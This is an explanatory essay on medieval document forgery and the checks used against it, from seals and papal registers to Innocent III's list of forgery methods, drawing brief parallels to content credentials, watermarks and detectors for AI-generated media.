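# What medieval methods of detecting forged documents suggest for authenticating media in the age of AI

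## How common was forgery in the Middle Ages, and what does checking a document involve?

Forged documents were common in medieval Europe, especially between the tenth and thirteenth centuries. Most concerned land, income, jurisdiction or rank, and most came from monasteries and cathedrals, whose members did much of the writing. Kings, popes and judges developed ways to test the documents presented to them. Since the seventeenth century, scholars have turned this testing into a discipline called diplomatics, which studies the form, making and transmission of documents to judge whether they are genuine. Software that produces convincing text, images, sound and video at almost no cost has now raised a similar problem for other kinds of record. Some of the remedies, such as signed statements of a file's origin, hidden marks, databases of known files and programs that look for signs of machine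 authorship, have medieval counterparts with a long history of success and failure.

### Charters, writs and papal bulls

Rohr's lecture on the study of charters, *Ein gefälschtes Mittelalter?* (2004), explains that the Middle Ages had no generally binding law book apart from Roman law and the old Germanic codes. The position of a church or a nobleman therefore depended largely on individual privileges granted by rulers and popes. An opponent could contest a royal or papal privilege only by showing that it was forged.

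Grants were usually recorded in charters, which the beneficiaries kept as proof. English kings also sent writs, short sealed letters that gave an order or a notice. Officials often read them out in a local court. Karn, in *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century*, a study of small religious houses in southern England, writes that the king used writs to tell particular local landholders what he had arranged and expected them to act on it. The papal bull took its name from the *bulla*, the lead seal that hung from it on a string. According to Rohr, the string was silk for letters that contained legal provisions and hemp for simpler instructions.

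In principle a ruler's writing office, the chancery, drafted and sealed the ruler's documents. Most royal courts had at most a handful of scribes, who often also had duties at a local religious house, according to the University of Exeter's *Forgery of official documents by monks was rife across medieval Europe* (2021), a summary of a book by its historian Levi Roach. These scribes modelled new charters on old ones and often repeated the terms word for word. Similarly, Theo Kölzer, who edited the charters of the Frankish emperor Louis the Pious (814–840), describes Louis's chancery in *Editio finita*, a prize lecture of 2017, as having a modest permanent core, with many other people who knew how to produce an imperial charter in the correct form. Earlier scholars had pictured it as a sort of Prussian office with a clear hierarchy.

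### Why forging cost so little

Sometimes the beneficiary of a royal charter wrote it. Kölzer, in *Ein »Neufund« zur merowingischen Diplomatik*, mentions two genuine charters of Louis for the abbey of Saint-Denis near Paris. A royal notary wrote one, and the abbey produced the other. A monastery that could write genuine royal charters also had the skills to forge them.

Forgers also had models to work from. *Understanding early medieval formulaic language* (Quaas and Walther) describes the charter as a set of standard parts, each with recognisable wording, and explains that scribes worked from formulae, which were charters with the names taken out. Anyone who owned a book of these, or a single genuine charter, had a template. *Charter Forgeries in Medieval England and Royalty's Response* (Lin, 2022) finds that forgers usually copied a genuine charter and changed the names, dates, places or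 rights, or altered a passage on a genuine sheet to their advantage, and seldom invented a text from nothing. The work still required the right languages, practice with parchment and ink, and some knowledge of the period, so it was easy only for people with training. A religious house without such a person could bring one in, as St Augustine's Abbey in Canterbury did with Guerno, a monk of Soissons known as a forger.

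Control of the archive probably mattered most. Lin notes that until the thirteenth century English kings kept no copies of the charters they granted, and had to rely on memory or on whatever the recipient brought. The recipients' archives were fragile. *Forgery and the Literacy of the Early Common Law* (O'Brien, 1995) lists fires at Canterbury in 1067, Crowland in 1091, Worcester in 1113 and Gloucester in 1122, and cites an estimate that English churches compiled no more than half a dozen cartularies (books of copies of their charters) before 1150. A known fire could explain almost any gap. A chronicle written in the name of Ingulf, abbot of Crowland, says that the fire of 1091 burned the abbey's royal charters, except for some he had already taken out to teach young monks Old English. It then gives the text of those charters. Its real author probably worked in the fifteenth century, and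 historians still cited it as a genuine source into the nineteenth.

Around 1060 to 1065, the monks of Saint-Denis forged a royal charter using documents from their own archive. They were in conflict with the local bishop and wanted an old royal document that would keep him out. They glued two papyrus charters of seventh-century kings face down onto the two parchment charters of Louis, so that the blank backs made one writing surface 77 centimetres wide. They also glued in a private papyrus charter. On the blank surface they wrote, in a fair imitation of the old script, a charter of King Dagobert I that forbade bishops to exercise any power in the abbey without the consent of the abbot and monks. The forgery used five originals, whose contents were probably no longer useful. Archivists separated the layers in the 1840s. A century and a half later, the Paris historian Daniel Sonzogni noticed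 seventh-century letters in mirror writing on the charters of Louis, where the ink had come off on the parchment.

### How many documents were false

Nobody knows what share of all medieval documents were forged, but scholars have counted forgeries in several collections. The best-known English figure comes from Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (1979). Of 164 charters in the name of King Edward the Confessor, who died in 1066, Clanchy classed 44 (27 per cent) as spurious, 64 (39 per cent) as genuine and 56 (34 per cent) as undecided. Lin repeated the count with the current version of the catalogue Clanchy used and found at least 64 certain forgeries (39 per cent).

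Two things explain most of the rise. Clanchy relied on a 1968 catalogue, and scholars have since settled many of the doubtful cases, judging most of those charters forged. Lin also suspects that Clanchy counted as genuine some charters that had only a genuine core. In one, Edward confirms his mother's gift to the Old Minster at Winchester. The main text comes from a genuine charter, but someone added a final phrase that gives the church ten more hides of land at Hayling.

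Forgeries cluster in particular archives. Westminster Abbey had 41 charters in Edward's name, and on current assessments 33 are forgeries. This one abbey may therefore account for about half of Lin's total. Nearly half of its 46 charters in the name of William the Conqueror are also false.

Forgery appears to be far less common among bishops' documents. *Why Forge Episcopal Acta?*, an essay first printed in 2005, surveys more than 6,000 *acta* (formal documents) of English bishops and finds over 110 apparent forgeries, a little under 2 per cent. Including at least 40 more doubtful items raises the figure to about 2.5 per cent. The essay presents the total as provisional. It relies mainly on items the series editors had already marked as suspect, the series was only two-thirds complete, and the volumes then available left out the bishops of Rochester and the earlier bishops of Worcester, whose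 cathedral priories were notorious forgers. The true figure is therefore likely to be higher, though hardly as high as for Edward's charters. A grant from a long-dead king was worth more than a bishop's routine confirmation, and nobody who had served the king was left to deny it.

Kölzer's edition of Louis the Pious's charters contains 418 texts, and a good third of them are forgeries or genuine texts that someone later altered. His verdict differs from the older standard reference work's on one charter in five. For example, Louis's supposed charters for the early Saxon bishoprics turned out to be forgeries after Halberstadt and Hildesheim had already celebrated their anniversaries.

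All these figures depend on what people kept. Churches preserved archives far better than lay families, few of whose papers survive from before the thirteenth century, so Karn thinks we probably cannot know how common lay forgery was. Churches also threw out genuine documents they no longer needed, or used them up, as at Saint-Denis. A forgery that supported a lasting claim was more likely to survive than a genuine letter about a finished matter, which raises the measured share of forgeries, although skilful forgeries that still pass as genuine lower it.

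The figures also depend on how forgery is defined. *Rethinking Medieval Forgeries* (2022) explains that in modern scholarship the word can cover any item with unoriginal elements or later changes, whatever the reason for them, and that copies, imitations, revisions and interpolations (passages inserted later) fall between the genuine and the false. Kölzer's third includes the altered texts, while Clanchy's 27 per cent apparently leaves some of them out.

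Scholars are also sometimes too suspicious. On the Exeter Medieval Studies Blog, Roach defends the authenticity of a charter of Emperor Otto I for Worms, where a mistake about an erasure had gone uncorrected for more than a century. The scribe who wrote its opening line also wrote that of a charter Otto issued at Pavia in January 970. Roach thinks it scarcely conceivable that this otherwise unknown scribe was forging at Worms more than a decade later, and treats both charters as authentic. The German publicist Heribert Illig took suspicion much further. After reading the proceedings of a large conference on medieval forgeries, he argued in a 1996 bestseller that the years from 614 to 911 had never happened. Rohr replies that Illig treated slanted chronicles, altered texts and outright forgeries as the same thing.

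### Why people forged

Historians have long asked how monks could forge documents when the Church condemned lying. Clanchy's answer starts with the Norman Conquest of 1066. The old Benedictine abbeys had held lands and liberties for generations, but their new rulers knew nothing of these, and royal courts increasingly wanted specific documents where vague ones had once been enough. Monks therefore put rights they believed they already had into the form that courts now accepted. Clanchy saw the forgers as "experts entrenched at the centre of literary and intellectual culture", and their work as modernising the record more than deceiving anyone.

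Karn accepts this for ancient houses such as St Albans and Glastonbury but finds that it fits much of the twelfth century badly. Priories founded in that century had no ancient rights to modernise, but they also forged documents, often within a few years of the events in question. Breamore, a poor Hampshire priory founded in the 1130s, forged a charter of Henry I. Nearly every property in the charter was disputed. One was the church of Whitsbury, whose owner, Ingelram, had apparently promised it to Breamore, then became a monk at Reading Abbey and gave it to Reading instead.

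Breamore's rivals also forged documents. Reading had a genuine writ of Henry I about Whitsbury, and seems to have produced a second version with extra words that stressed Ingelram's gift. Christchurch Priory, which contested land at Stanpit with Breamore, forged one charter of King Stephen and another of Henry II. These forgeries did little to win lawsuits. Henry II settled the dispute over the church in 1164 by asking the abbot of Reading to let Breamore have it, in exchange for five pounds of incense a year. Bishop Henry of Winchester, who is named in Breamore's forgery, witnessed the settlement. Karn concludes that forgery was an everyday tactic, more useful for starting a negotiation than for winning a case.

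This is partly because most land disputes probably came before local courts, where landholders tied to one another by marriage and lordship judged by custom. Clergy were outsiders there, and being skilled writers did not make them good at arguing a case. In one miracle story, Archbishop Lanfranc of Canterbury prays to St Dunstan for help on the night before such a hearing. Lowe, in the *History Today* review *Forging Ahead*, reports that Roach sees something similar in the tenth and eleventh centuries. Rival houses answered forgeries with forgeries of their own instead of challenging them, because they wanted standing more than victory in court. However, Roach places the audience closer to home than Karn does, saying in the University of Exeter's summary that "people lied to their friends not to their enemies".

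Lin raises a different objection to Clanchy, that the spread of writing does not explain why churches broke their own rules, and that many forgeries made new claims, such as Canterbury's supremacy over York. The forgers also knew they were doing wrong. The Canterbury writer Eadmer declared that a false entry in sacred history kills its author's soul each time someone reads it, yet the historian Richard Southern concluded that Eadmer took part in the Canterbury forgeries of the early 1120s, or at least knew of them.

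Clanchy and Karn drew on different archives, and both can be right about their own. Neither counts how many forged charters recorded rights that the house really held. Such a count would be hard to make, since the forged charter is often the main evidence for the right.

### Four kinds of check

In 1187 Henry II heard a dispute between the abbot of Bury St Edmunds and the archbishop of Canterbury over who had the right to try a killing on a Suffolk manor. Each side read out a charter of Edward the Confessor that supported its claim. According to Lin, the king admitted with some embarrassment that the charters were equally old and contradicted each other, told the parties that whoever could take the right should take it, and walked out.

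Henry could have turned to four things, but none of them helped much. One was the mark attached to the document, normally a seal, the impression of an engraved die in wax or lead. A seal is useful as long as only the issuer can make the impression, but forgers cut their own dies. One modern counterpart is the content credential, a cryptographically signed statement of a media file's origin and edits in a format set by the industry coalition C2PA. Another is the watermark, a signal that a generator places in its output for software to read.

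He might also have checked the issuer's own record, if Edward's court had kept one. A register lets the issuer compare the petitioner's document with what the office actually sent out, but only to the extent that the register is complete. The modern counterpart is a registry of media files, which can find identical or similar files using fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's content.

The most common medieval check was to ask people who could attest to the grant. O'Brien observes that most recorded English lawsuits of the period explicitly mention spoken testimony, although written evidence became more common under Henry II. But Edward had been dead for more than 120 years, so no living person could have witnessed the grant. For a video or a recording, the equivalent check is corroboration from people who were present or from independent footage.

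That left the document's internal features: its wording, script, layout and material. Checking these needs no help from the issuer, but it needs reliable specimens for comparison and someone who knows what to look for. A systematic method came only in 1681, from the French monk Jean Mabillon. The modern counterpart is the detector, software that classifies content as AI-made or not using only the content itself.

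Some of these checks are impossible when the original is lost. Only 92 of Louis the Pious's charters survive as originals, along with 25 pseudo-originals, which are forgeries made as single sheets to pass for originals. The other texts, about seven in ten, survive only as later copies, without the original seal, script or parchment. Scholars have to judge these mainly by their wording and by what other sources record.

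### Authentic and true

A seal, a register entry or a familiar script helps to settle whether a document comes from the person named as its issuer. Whether its statements are true is a separate question. Some time after Henry of Winchester became bishop in 1129, a knight named Orricus claimed the right to present clergy to the church of Sopley and asked him to install the canons of Breamore there. Henry agreed and confirmed the arrangement by charter. Christchurch Priory then proved from old documents and local testimony that the church was its own, and the bishop's synod cancelled the charter. Henry later wrote that he had acted "through ignorance of the relevant facts". The charter was authentic, but it rested on a false statement that no examination of the seal or handwriting would have revealed.

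An issuer could also put false information in his own charter. In the early 1170s the prior of Buckland in Somerset killed the priory's steward, and the founder, William of Earley, had reason to fear that the king would confiscate its land. Karn argues that William replaced his foundation charter with a new one that recorded a gift of the land to his uncle, an archdeacon, for some future religious house. The crown never took the land. Karn calls the document a self-forgery because William issued it himself but the gift was fictitious.

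Clanchy had the opposite case in mind, a false charter for a right that the monks really held. A judge who exposed such a charter had shown that it was worthless as evidence, but still had to find out who owned the land. Signed media leave a similar gap, because a content credential can establish which camera recorded a video but not whether someone staged the scene.

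## Did seals stop forgers?

Seals did not stop forgers, who could cut their own dies or use a genuine seal with a false text. By the end of the twelfth century, the papal court had a detailed list of these tricks and the traces they left.

### How seals worked

English royal clerks made seals from beeswax and resin, which they shaped with a metal matrix, according to Lancaster University's *Charters, Cartularies and Other Administrative Records*. The Anglo-Saxons used seals to close letters, but apparently not to validate charters. Gervase of Canterbury, a monk and chronicler, named Edward the Confessor as the first English king to hang wax seals on his charters "as a testimony of the truth". The practice was well established by the end of William the Conqueror's reign, and lords of all kinds soon took it up.

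To seal a writ, a clerk cut two strips along the foot of the parchment, leaving both attached at one end. He passed the wider strip, called the tongue, through soft wax and pressed the wax with the matrix. He then folded the sheet small, placed it on the seal and tied the bundle together with the narrower strip. Larger and more formal charters often had seals on cords threaded through the parchment.

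*Lectures on the History of the Papal Chancery* (Poole, 1915) describes how the papal chancery sealed letters with lead. The clerk folded up the foot of the letter, looped a string through holes in the fold, and ran both strands through a piece of lead, which a hammer blow stamped between two dies. From the time of Paschal II (1099–1118), one side gave the pope's name and the other showed the heads of St Paul and St Peter with a cross between them. Each pope needed a new die for his name, but the die with the apostles could serve several popes, and one remained in use for nearly seventy years.

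The chancery could also fold a letter and run the string through all the layers, so that nobody could read it without cutting the string or tearing the parchment. Very few of these "letters close" survive. Most papal letters and royal charters were open, because their owners needed to show them repeatedly. Their seals hung below the writing, so anyone who had the document could alter the text without breaking the seal.

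### Why judges looked at the seal first

By the middle of the twelfth century, a seal was the usual sign that the person named in a document had agreed to it. A judge could ask for one even if he knew nothing about old handwriting.

In 1123, when the archbishops of Canterbury and York were both in Rome, Canterbury's representatives raised their church's claim to authority over York. They relied on forged privileges in the names of earlier popes. Poole dated these to 1072, but Southern later placed the Canterbury forgeries in the early 1120s. The later date fits Poole's own observation that Archbishop Ralph of Canterbury did not mention the documents when he set out his church's case at length in 1120.

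Hugh the Chantor, who wrote the surviving account, was a York man and enjoyed the story. The Romans heard the documents read and asked whether they had seals. Canterbury's men said that they had left the sealed originals at home and brought copies. The Romans asked if they would swear that the originals had seals, and they went out to discuss it. One wanted to swear for the good of the church, but the others feared perjury, and they agreed to say that the seals had perished or been lost. Some of the Romans laughed, since it was odd for lead to perish while parchment survived. Canterbury's men then suggested that popes had perhaps not used seals then. The Romans replied that seals went back to Gregory the Great, who died in 604, and that their church still had some of his sealed privileges.

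York's representatives then produced their own letters, which also had no seals. Nobody objected, because the court already knew the texts. Poole suggests that officials had checked the recent letters in the papal registers and the older ones in Bede or in a collection of papal letters. So the court asked for the seal first, but a reliable record held by the issuer could take its place.

The missing seals defeated Canterbury that day. Other forgers made sure that they had seals to show.

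### The forged matrices of Westminster Abbey

The monks of Westminster had at least five forged royal matrices between the late eleventh and the mid-twelfth century. The matrices are lost, but their impressions survive on forged documents. Historians know of no other forged matrix in the name of Edward the Confessor or William the Conqueror. T. A. M. Bishop and Pierre Chaplais identified the impressions in the 1950s. Chaplais also recognised several of the scribes, whose ordinary handwriting appears in the abbots' genuine charters, and named them Powick, Lewes and Hurley after places in those charters.

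| Forged matrix | Who used it | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Edward the Confessor, older | One unidentified scribe, on a single surviving document | Late eleventh century |
| Edward the Confessor, newer | The Powick and Lewes scribes | About 1138 |
| William the Conqueror | The Lewes scribe | Probably after 1138 |
| Henry I | The Hurley scribe, on two documents | After about 1120 |
| Stephen | The Lewes scribe, then a forger of the thirteenth century | After 1149 |

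The newer Edward matrix was probably made as part of a campaign to have the king declared a saint. The monk Osbert of Clare presented a Life of Edward to a papal legate in 1138, and the abbey forged two grand charters in Edward's name for the same campaign. Both charters refer to the king's seal, so they needed one. The older matrix had apparently disappeared by then.

The scribes also differed in how they sealed documents. The Lewes scribe, who was active into the 1150s, used red-brown wax when white was usual, put most of his Edward seals on upside down, and hung them on parchment tongues. The Powick scribe used the same matrix but hung his seals on cords. Each man therefore seems to have prepared the parchment, written the text and sealed it himself. By then, separate specialists were taking over these jobs in the royal chancery.

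Henry I's seal is the most revealing case. The Lewes scribe forged a charter in Henry's name, but the seal on it is a genuine impression of Henry's fourth seal, which someone moved from another document. The Hurley scribe had a forged matrix of Henry's seal, perhaps at Hurley in Berkshire, where Westminster had a dependent priory. If the abbey had kept its forged matrices in one place, the Lewes scribe probably would not have needed a seal from a real charter. The forgers probably kept their own tools, and may not have known about all of each other's work. This argument rests on three documents, and most Westminster forgeries have lost their seals, so new finds could change this conclusion.

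An incident at St Albans around the same time makes private matrices more believable. Abbot Ralph found an unengraved seal on the workbench of Anketil, a monk and goldsmith. Fearing that someone meant to use it against him, he removed the prior from office. A large abbey had the metalworking skills to make a matrix, and its abbot might not know that someone was making one.

The Lewes scribe also wrote two surviving forgeries for the cathedral priory at Coventry and one for Gloucester Abbey, and seems to have been able to use the Edward and William matrices for them. The Gloucester charter, in William's name, has pinkish-red wax like that on the scribe's Stephen forgery. One of the Coventry charters, in Edward's name, still has its cords but has lost its seal, which was presumably made with the Westminster matrix.

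Making a matrix took skill, but after that each impression needed only a little wax. The wrong colour and the upside-down king might have worried an examiner who had several genuine seals of Edward to compare, but few people in the 1150s can have had even one.

### Genuine seals on false texts

A forger who moved a genuine seal from one document to another did not need a matrix. The British Library has a writ of Edward the Confessor for Christ Church, Canterbury, the only surviving English document with an identifiable seal from before 1066 still attached. Hudson and Duffy (2022), in *Under the Impression*, find no sign that anyone moved the seal there from another document. The strip that holds it comes from the same sheet as the text, and the design matches another impression of Edward's seal that was once in Paris.

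Scholars had long known that a Canterbury scribe erased and rewrote the last seven of the text's ten lines around 1100. In 2017 Duffy photographed the writ under fourteen bands of light, from near ultraviolet to near infrared. The images showed erased writing under every part of the text, including the three opening lines, which most scholars had accepted as original. They revealed at least eleven erased lines, in more than one layer.

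One erased phrase seems to read "his own men", where the visible text has "their own men". The scribe had apparently turned a grant of rights to the archbishop into a grant to the whole community. Hudson and Duffy connect this with the disputes of the 1090s between Archbishop Anselm and King William Rufus over Canterbury's lands. A king could reopen an archbishop's rights whenever a new archbishop took office, but the community of monks continued from one archbishop to the next. The scribe could have used any old parchment, and he probably forged another charter on a sheet without Edward's seal. Hudson and Duffy conclude that he chose this sheet because the seal was attached to it.

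The images cannot show whether the erased writ was itself genuine. One of the lower layers may be an unrelated text, left from an earlier use of the parchment. A medieval judge who checked the seal and its attachment would have found nothing wrong with either.

### The Milan letter of September 1198

Forgers could also move a lead seal from one letter to another. Innocent III, who became pope in January 1198, dealt with such a case in his first year. A clerk in Milan had presented the cathedral chapter with a papal letter ordering it to give him a canon's position and its income. The chapter was suspicious and sent the letter back to Rome.

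Poole prints Innocent's reply of 4 September. The wording and handwriting of the suspect letter made the pope a little doubtful, but the seal was genuine. This astonished him, since he knew he had never approved the letter. He looked at the seal more closely and saw that the lead was slightly swollen at the top, where the string went in. He had someone pull gently on the string there. One strand came out easily, its end still showing the mark of a cut, while the other stayed firmly in the lead.

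The forger had started with a genuine papal letter. He cut one strand of its string where it entered the lead, which freed the seal and string from the parchment. He then threaded the cut strand through the false letter and pushed its end back into the lead, which he had probably heated to make room. The seal now hung from the false letter on its original string, with the other strand uncut. Innocent sent the letter back to Milan so that the canons could see the evidence.

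The investigation began with the pope's knowledge that he had not sent the letter. The canons of Milan did not know this, and the seal would have looked right to them. If they had not doubted the letter, the clerk would probably have got his place.

### Nine kinds of forgery

In his reply, Innocent taught the chapter what to look for. The copy in his register describes seven kinds of forgery. The version in the Decretals of Gregory IX, the official collection of church law issued in 1234, adds two more, both about removing a whole text. Auguste Boudinhon's *Forgery, Forger* (Catholic Encyclopedia, 1909) credits all nine to Innocent, but Poole found the extra two in neither the register nor an early collection of Innocent's rulings.

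| Type | What the forger did | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| False seal | Attached a counterfeit seal to a letter | Register |
| Genuine seal transferred | Pulled out the whole string and used a new one to attach the seal to a false letter | Register |
| Genuine seal transferred | Cut the string under the fold of the parchment, where the cut was hard to see, and mended it with similar string on a false letter | Register |
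| Genuine seal transferred | Cut one strand at the top of the seal, threaded it through a false letter and pushed it back into the lead, as at Milan | Register |
| Genuine text altered | Changed something in a sealed letter by a slight erasure | Register |
| Genuine text altered | Washed off the writing with water or wine, whitened the sheet with chalk and other substances, and wrote a new text | Decretals only |
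| Genuine text altered | Removed the writing and glued a very thin sheet of the same size, with a new text, over the old one | Decretals only |
| Unauthorised hands | Knowingly accepted a papal letter from someone other than the pope or his sealing officer | Register |
| Slipped in for sealing | Put a false letter into a pile of genuine ones, so that the chancery sealed it by mistake | Register |

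Only one of Innocent III's nine kinds of forgery depends on a counterfeit seal, and seven use a genuine one. The remaining kind is a letter received through unauthorised hands, which might have either. Innocent considered anyone who knowingly accepted such a letter guilty of forgery. The Canterbury writ is much older than the Decretals, but it closely resembles the kind in which a forger removes the text and writes a new one above a real seal.

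Innocent thought that a careful examiner could catch most of these forgeries. The examiner should look at how the strings were joined and compare the seal with one known to be genuine. He should check whether the die had slipped, the impression was blunt, or the lead was swollen in one place and sunken in another. Unauthorised letters and letters slipped into the pile were harder to catch because their seals could be normal, so the examiner had to judge the wording, the handwriting and the quality of the parchment.

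A busy office made the last trick easier, because the officer who sealed the letters can hardly have known the history of each one. Henry of Würzburg, who wrote a poem about the papal court in the early 1260s, guessed that it had about a hundred scribes. In his account, a letter took five days. A clerk drafted the petition on the first day, the pope received it on the second, a scribe wrote out the letter on the third, an officer sealed it on the fourth, and the petitioner could leave Rome on the fifth.

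Later church lawyers reduced the examination to six points in a Latin verse: form, style, string, parchment, erasure and seal. If a judge was still unsure, he was supposed to ask the papal office named as the letter's source.

### Specimens, dots and delivery

Bishops needed a specimen to compare seals against, and Innocent had supplied one in May 1198, four months before the Milan case. He had discovered a group of forgers in Rome with counterfeit seals in his own name and that of his predecessor, Celestine III, and many letters bearing them. He wrote to the archbishop of Rheims, and in the same terms to the other archbishops and their bishops, telling them to investigate suspicious letters, starting by comparing the seals. He had one of the forgers' seals attached to the letter next to his own so that recipients could see the difference.

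Examiners could count the dots on a papal seal, which ran round the edge, marked off the apostles' heads, and filled in St Peter's hair and beard. Conrad of Mure, who wrote a manual of letter-writing in 1275, explained that the dots made the seal harder to forge and forgeries easier to detect. Poole collected the figures from surviving seals. The die used for the apostles' side until 1179 had 16 dots in St Peter's beard, and the next one had 28. From 1181 the apostles' side had 73 dots round its edge. On the side with the pope's name, Celestine III's seal had 49 dots round the edge and Innocent III's had 48.

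Examiners probably paid less attention to the side with the name. Each pope had his own die for that side, and some reigns were too short for people to learn the number of dots. The edge of the lead also wears away, so even a modern scholar cannot always count every dot. One litigant argued that a letter was false because its seal lacked a single dot. Innocent summoned the parties and heard the case again, so he never had to rule on the dot. Counting dots could catch a careless copy or one based on an outdated seal, but a forger who had a genuine letter could count them too.

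Innocent's other main defence was to control how letters reached people. In May 1198 he ordered that people receive papal letters only from him or from an official appointed to hand them out. Only people of high standing could send a messenger, who had to be suitable and collect the letter from the chancery or the pope. Anyone who already had a forged letter had to destroy it or hand it over within twenty days. Under these rules, the holder needed to have got a letter in the proper way, even if its seal was genuine.

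The rules still depended on honest officials. In 1489 the papal government convicted two of its own staff, Domenico of Viterbo and Francesco Maldente, of forging documents, including a bull that allowed priests in Norway to celebrate Mass without wine.

In times of trouble, Gregory VII (1073–1085) twice sent a letter without the lead seal because he feared that someone would seize the seal and attach it to a forgery. Poole thinks he probably used wax instead. Omitting the lead seal was a measure for emergencies, since it left the genuine letter without its usual proof.

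### Replacing the seal

A ruler whose seal had gone missing could replace the matrix and cancel what the old one had approved. In 1191 Roger Malchine, vice-chancellor to Richard I of England, drowned off Cyprus on the way to the crusade with the royal seal hanging from his neck. The seal seems to have been recovered. Three years later Richard, angry about a truce that he blamed on his chancellor, took the seal away from him, had a new one made, and announced that he would not be bound by anything done with the old one. His reasons were that the chancellor had used it unwisely and that it had been out of royal control when Malchine drowned.

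The chronicler Hoveden, in *The Annals*, reports a similar order in 1198. All clergy and laymen who had charters or confirmations under the old seal had to bring them for renewal under the new one, or the documents would no longer be valid. Round (1895), in *Richard the First's Change of Seal (1198)*, dates the change to that year, and Ailes (1982), in *The Origins of the Royal Arms of England*, dates Richard's first great seal from 1189 to 1198. If they are right, Richard kept using the supposedly unsafe seal for about four years after denouncing it.

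Money was probably a large part of the explanation. Richard's brother John succeeded him in 1199 and almost at once issued a charter about the fees, translated in Fordham University's *Fees for Use of the Great Seal, 1199*. According to the charter, a confirmation that added nothing new had cost twelve marks and five shillings under Richard, when the proper price was eighteen shillings and four pence. A mark was worth thirteen shillings and four pence, so people had paid nine times the proper price. A renewal under the new seal was essentially a confirmation of this kind. A later chronicle reports that many people who could not reach Richard in England, including the prior of St Albans, followed him to Normandy and paid what he asked.

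Still, the policy offered some protection, because it cancelled anything a thief or careless official had sealed with the old matrix and forced people to show their charters to royal clerks. However, a clerk who failed to recognise a forgery and renewed it gave its owner a genuine royal charter, and people whose charters were already genuine had to pay for the security.

Even a small change to a seal could throw doubt on genuine letters. Between his election and his consecration, Innocent III did not yet have a die with his name, so he sealed letters with the apostles' side alone. Recipients in distant provinces were not used to these half-seals, and on 3 April 1198 he had to declare the letters as valid as any others. In 1252 the apostles' die broke while Innocent IV was at Perugia. The chancery announced a replacement on 5 July, then cancelled it because the heads were too coarse.

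### What a seal could prove

Innocent III had drawn up the rules for detecting forged seals, but forgeries still got past him. Late in 1205 the abbey of Evesham and the bishop of Worcester came before him to dispute the abbey's claim to be free of the bishop's authority. The abbey's representative, the monk Thomas of Marlborough, produced two bulls of Pope Constantine dated 709 and 710, along with recent grants from Clement III and Celestine III. Constantine's bulls were forgeries, which Poole dates to the tenth century.

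The bishop's lawyer objected that nobody in England knew what Constantine's parchment, style, string or seal should look like. He also said that a notorious forger, Nicholas of Warwick, had brought the recent grants from Rome. Innocent felt the documents and pulled at the seal and the parchment to see whether they would separate. After passing the documents round the cardinals, he held up Constantine's privilege and told the English that documents of this sort were well known in Rome and "could not be forged". He declared the recent grants genuine too, and later quoted both of Constantine's supposed bulls in a confirmation of his own.

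Innocent had checked whether a genuine seal had been moved to a false letter, as in Milan, and found no sign of it. He could not check whether the seal itself was counterfeit, because he had probably never seen one of Constantine's seals. A five-hundred-year-old seal known to be genuine would have been hard to find even in Rome.

A seal alone proved only that a particular matrix had stamped a particular piece of wax or lead. To conclude that a pope or king had approved the text, a judge needed an impression known to come from the issuer's matrix for comparison. He also had to be satisfied that the matrix had stayed in the issuer's hands, that the seal had always belonged to that sheet, and that nobody had changed the writing since the sealing.

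A recent letter from a living pope could meet all these conditions. The chancery had the dies, could supply specimens, and could often say whether it had sent the letter. This probably explains why the Milan clerk, who used the name of a living pope, failed, while the monks of Evesham, who relied on a pope dead for nearly five centuries, succeeded.

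## Did registers and duplicate copies work better than seals?

Registers and duplicate copies worked better than seals against anyone who tampered with a document in his own possession, because he could not easily reach a copy that someone else kept. They were much weaker against forgeries with dates from before the record began. Clerks could also copy a false document into the record by mistake, and it then looked as genuine as the rest.

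### What the popes recorded

Popes kept copies of their letters long before 1198, but most of these early registers are lost. From the century and a half before that date, Poole knew of only one surviving register, that of Gregory VII, and a small fragment of another. Gregory's register contains about 380 letters and other pieces. The clerk kept it carefully for about two years, then grew slack, and often resumed only when he had to record the decisions of a church council. It has no entries for Gregory's tenth year as pope.

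The series of papal registers is nearly continuous from the election of Innocent III in 1198. Poole estimates that Innocent's general register held about 4,800 letters when it was complete. It mixed privileges, which granted lasting rights, with letters about current business. One entry from between 1200 and 1205, summarised in British History Online's *Regesta 5*, concerns a dispute between the monks of Glastonbury and their bishop. The pope ordered a judge, whose name is missing, to assign each side, within three months, the churches it already held. He also forbade the bishop to take or keep the abbey's goods. If one of the parties later produced a letter with different terms, the chancery could compare it with this entry.

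Many letters never reached the register. The chancery entered the papal court's own letters without charge, though not all of them. Petitioners for a privilege or favour apparently had to pay a further fee for registration, and many seem to have decided that the sealed original was enough. Every English cathedral archive that Poole examined contained large numbers of papal letters missing from the registers. Stephen of Tournai, a twelfth-century bishop and church lawyer, believed that Rome kept copies of its letters on important matters, but the registers don't contain even all the political letters. Poole found no convincing rule for which letters were registered, and blamed the amount of work and possibly careless clerks.

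### Gerald of Wales and the accusative case

In 1198 the canons of St Davids chose Gerald of Wales, an archdeacon and writer, as their bishop. The king and the archbishop of Canterbury objected. According to the Dictionary of Welsh Biography, the quarrel grew into a dispute about whether St Davids was independent of Canterbury, lasted five years, and took Gerald to Rome three times.

Gerald showed the papal court letters from two earlier popes, and officials read them and looked at the seals. One evening, while Gerald was discussing the case with Innocent III in the pope's chamber, Innocent sent for a register that listed every archbishopric and the bishoprics under it. Someone read out the English part. It began with Canterbury, which "has these suffragan churches" (subordinate ones), and named Rochester, London and the others. Then, under the heading "Of Wales", it listed the churches of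 St Davids, Llandaff, Bangor and St Asaph.

Pope Innocent smiled and pointed out that St Davids was in the list. Gerald replied that the English churches were in the accusative case, as things that Canterbury "has", but the Welsh ones were not. Innocent thought this a good point and added that the register used such a heading only where it passed from one kingdom or province to the next. Gerald answered that Wales was part of the English kingdom, so the heading presumably had to mark a separate province. Innocent would say only, "You may take it that our Register is not against you."

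The story comes from Gerald, who had good reason to embellish it, but Poole was able to check part of it. A list of bishoprics from 1188 or 1189 has the same grammar and heading. The volume Innocent sent for was probably somewhat older.

Neither side could easily tamper with the register, but whoever compiled it had not been trying to settle this question, and the two men were left arguing over a case ending. The register did not win Gerald the bishopric. At Westminster Abbey on 10 November 1203, the archbishop of Canterbury announced that Geoffrey de Henelawe would be bishop (Steele, 2006, *Gerald of Wales and the Angevin Kings*). Gerald accepted the decision quietly, resigned as archdeacon and retired from public life.

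### Asking the office that issued the document

According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, a judge who discovered an obvious forgery had to reject it and punish the guilty party. He needed the church lawyers' rule about asking the office that had supposedly issued the letter only if he had doubts.

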